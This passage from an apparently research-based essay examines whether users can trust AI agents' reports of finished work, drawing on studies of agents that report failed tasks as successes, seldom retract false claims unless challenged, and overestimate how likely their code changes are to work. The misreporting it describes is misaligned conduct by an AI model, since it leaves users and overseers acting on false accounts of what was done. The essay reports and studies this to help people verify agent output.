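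Of the 1,504 episodes in which the conversation showed that the problem was resolved, the agent corrected itself without prompting in 3%. In 91%, it did so only after the developer pushed back. The method exaggerates this contrast because it was not designed to count mistakes that an agent caught before anyone objected. Still, users probably can't rely on an agent to retract a false report later.

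To estimate the missing rate, researchers could compare reports with logs to find false claims, then count how many of those claims the developers challenged. Finding the false claims is hard to automate. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge 99 claims against the logs, it accepted 66, while a person accepted only 36. They drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

Users also forget failures they noticed. Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 experienced users to recall a failure before showing them any examples. Only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 failure categories. When the researchers later showed them written scenarios, at least one user reported having experienced each of the 23.

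The premise does hold for some users. A developer who receives 20 reports a day and runs the program after each one may get more feedback than a pilot whose stall warning almost never sounds.

The older findings are too optimistic for users like the sales manager. Participants in the experiments by Dixon and by Wiczorek got such feedback after every trial, while these users rarely get it.

### 4. Stable reliability

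Even if the manager learns how often her agent's reports are right, that knowledge may go out of date when the developer replaces the model, changes its instructions or updates a tool. Advani found that models differ widely in how often they present failures as successes, so switching models could suddenly change how often a report of "done" is true.

How often agents report a failure as a success also depends on the task. In AppWorld, agents recorded success in 94.5% of their failed Spotify tasks and 65.2% of their failed Amazon tasks, which involved actions such as placing orders. A user who learned from Amazon tasks how far to trust an agent's reports would trust them too much on Spotify tasks.

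Users' complaints also change over time. Mittal and colleagues found that failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% of reported failures between January 2025 and June 2026, while complaints about agents wasting resources or stopping at the wrong time made up a growing share.

Tang and colleagues found that developers objected less often per message over time, but that a growing share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports. This may partly reflect a shift in the data from agents in code editors to agents on the command line, where users objected less often per message and a larger share of their objections concerned inaccurate reports. When the researchers analyzed the two settings separately, the rise in that share was no longer statistically clear in either.

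A separate check can also go out of date. The score of Advani's word-counting program fell from about 0.83 to 0.73 when he trained it on conversations from 2024 and tested it on newer models. The newer benchmark also differed from the old one, so the change in models may not explain the whole drop.

Alarm systems change too, and frequent variation could help people monitor them. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people monitored a system better when its reliability switched every ten minutes than when it stayed constant. But an agent that behaves the same way for three months and then changes gives its user time to become complacent.

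The older findings mostly don't cover the effects of updates to agents. Tan and colleagues tested aids that stayed the same or got worse, but an update can also make an agent better at its work and worse at reporting its failures. The manager could check for this by having the agent redo a few past months after each update and comparing the totals with ones she has already verified.

### 5. No way to question an alarm

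The manager can ask her agent, "Are you sure about the Asia figure?" This seems like an advantage over an operator with a flashing light, but its value depends on how differently the agent would answer if the figure were wrong:

Odds after a "yes" = odds before × (chance of "yes" if the figure is right / chance of "yes" if it is wrong)

Suppose the figure has an 80% chance of being right. If the agent says "yes" to 95% of right figures and 90% of wrong ones, its "yes" raises that chance only to about 81%, so the manager learns almost nothing from the answer, though she may feel she has checked the figure.

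These numbers are only an illustration, but Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found something similar. Three models each attempted 100 programming tasks, and the researchers then asked the same models how likely the finished changes were to work:

| Model | Average estimate | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
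| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models were also barely better than chance at giving higher estimates to the changes that worked. They could read the code but not run it, so the experiment shows how useful a model's opinion is without showing how useful a new test would be.

Asking several models may not help much. Before any work began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The predictions probably agreed because they had a common source of error, like the two position estimates on the Royal Majesty.

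The wording of the question can affect how overconfident a model is. When Kaddour and colleagues told the models to look for bugs, all three became less overconfident. In one case, a change that was supposed to make a library program display a new identifier failed. An ordinary review had given it an 85% chance of working. The review that looked for bugs gave it 25%, after turning up another part of the program that would leave the identifier out.

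But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for changes that worked (11 points) and changes that failed (12 points), so it became more cautious but no better at telling them apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for the failures, though those differences could be due to chance.

Asking an agent to account for its work has a similar weakness, as the misleading reviews in Smyth's study showed. Passi and Singh call an agent's own explanation a poor substitute for an auditable record.

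A useful question makes the agent get new evidence. The manager could write, "Run the Asia query again and show me the number of rows and the latest sale date." If the software displays the tool's output directly, she doesn't have to rely on the agent's description of it. The pilots of flight 32 did something similar when they called up the engine and hydraulic displays to check a warning they doubted.

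The older findings may therefore be too pessimistic for users who can easily request new evidence, though not for those who only ask the agent whether it is sure.

### 6. A known list of faults

Unlike a plant, an agent may do a task nobody has given it before, and the task can go wrong in a way nobody has listed.

The biologists in Passi and Singh's study worried about one such fault. An agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward, by combining measurements of the leg with a separate record of when the fly was walking. The programming language Python numbers the items in a list from zero, while MATLAB starts at one. If the agent moved data between them without correcting for this, every label could shift by one video frame. The code would run without errors and the graph would still look plausible.

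Operators face unfamiliar faults too, as they did at Three Mile Island. But a plant's equipment stays largely the same from day to day, so what its engineers learn from one fault may help them with the next.

Steering lets users rule out some faults in advance, but only those they can anticipate. The laboratory team debated whether to give agents a short prompt with the goal and the data or a long one that also set out the intermediate steps. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the long one cost more to run. The team also feared that a long prompt would give away the solution it was supposed to test. Ordinary users don't have that worry, but they save little by delegating work if they have to write out every step.

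Knowledge of the subject can help catch faults that aren't on a list. The laboratory's lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks. If they didn't, he knew something had gone wrong earlier, even if he didn't yet know what. This check would not catch a shift of one frame, since the legs would still alternate.

The older findings apply once the agent reports a fault, because the user then has a warning to act on or ignore. They do not show whether users will recognize a fault that nobody has described. For those faults, the manager can use the researcher's method and check for something she knows must be true. If a customer in Tokyo placed a $400,000 order on September 28, for example, that order should appear in the Asia table.
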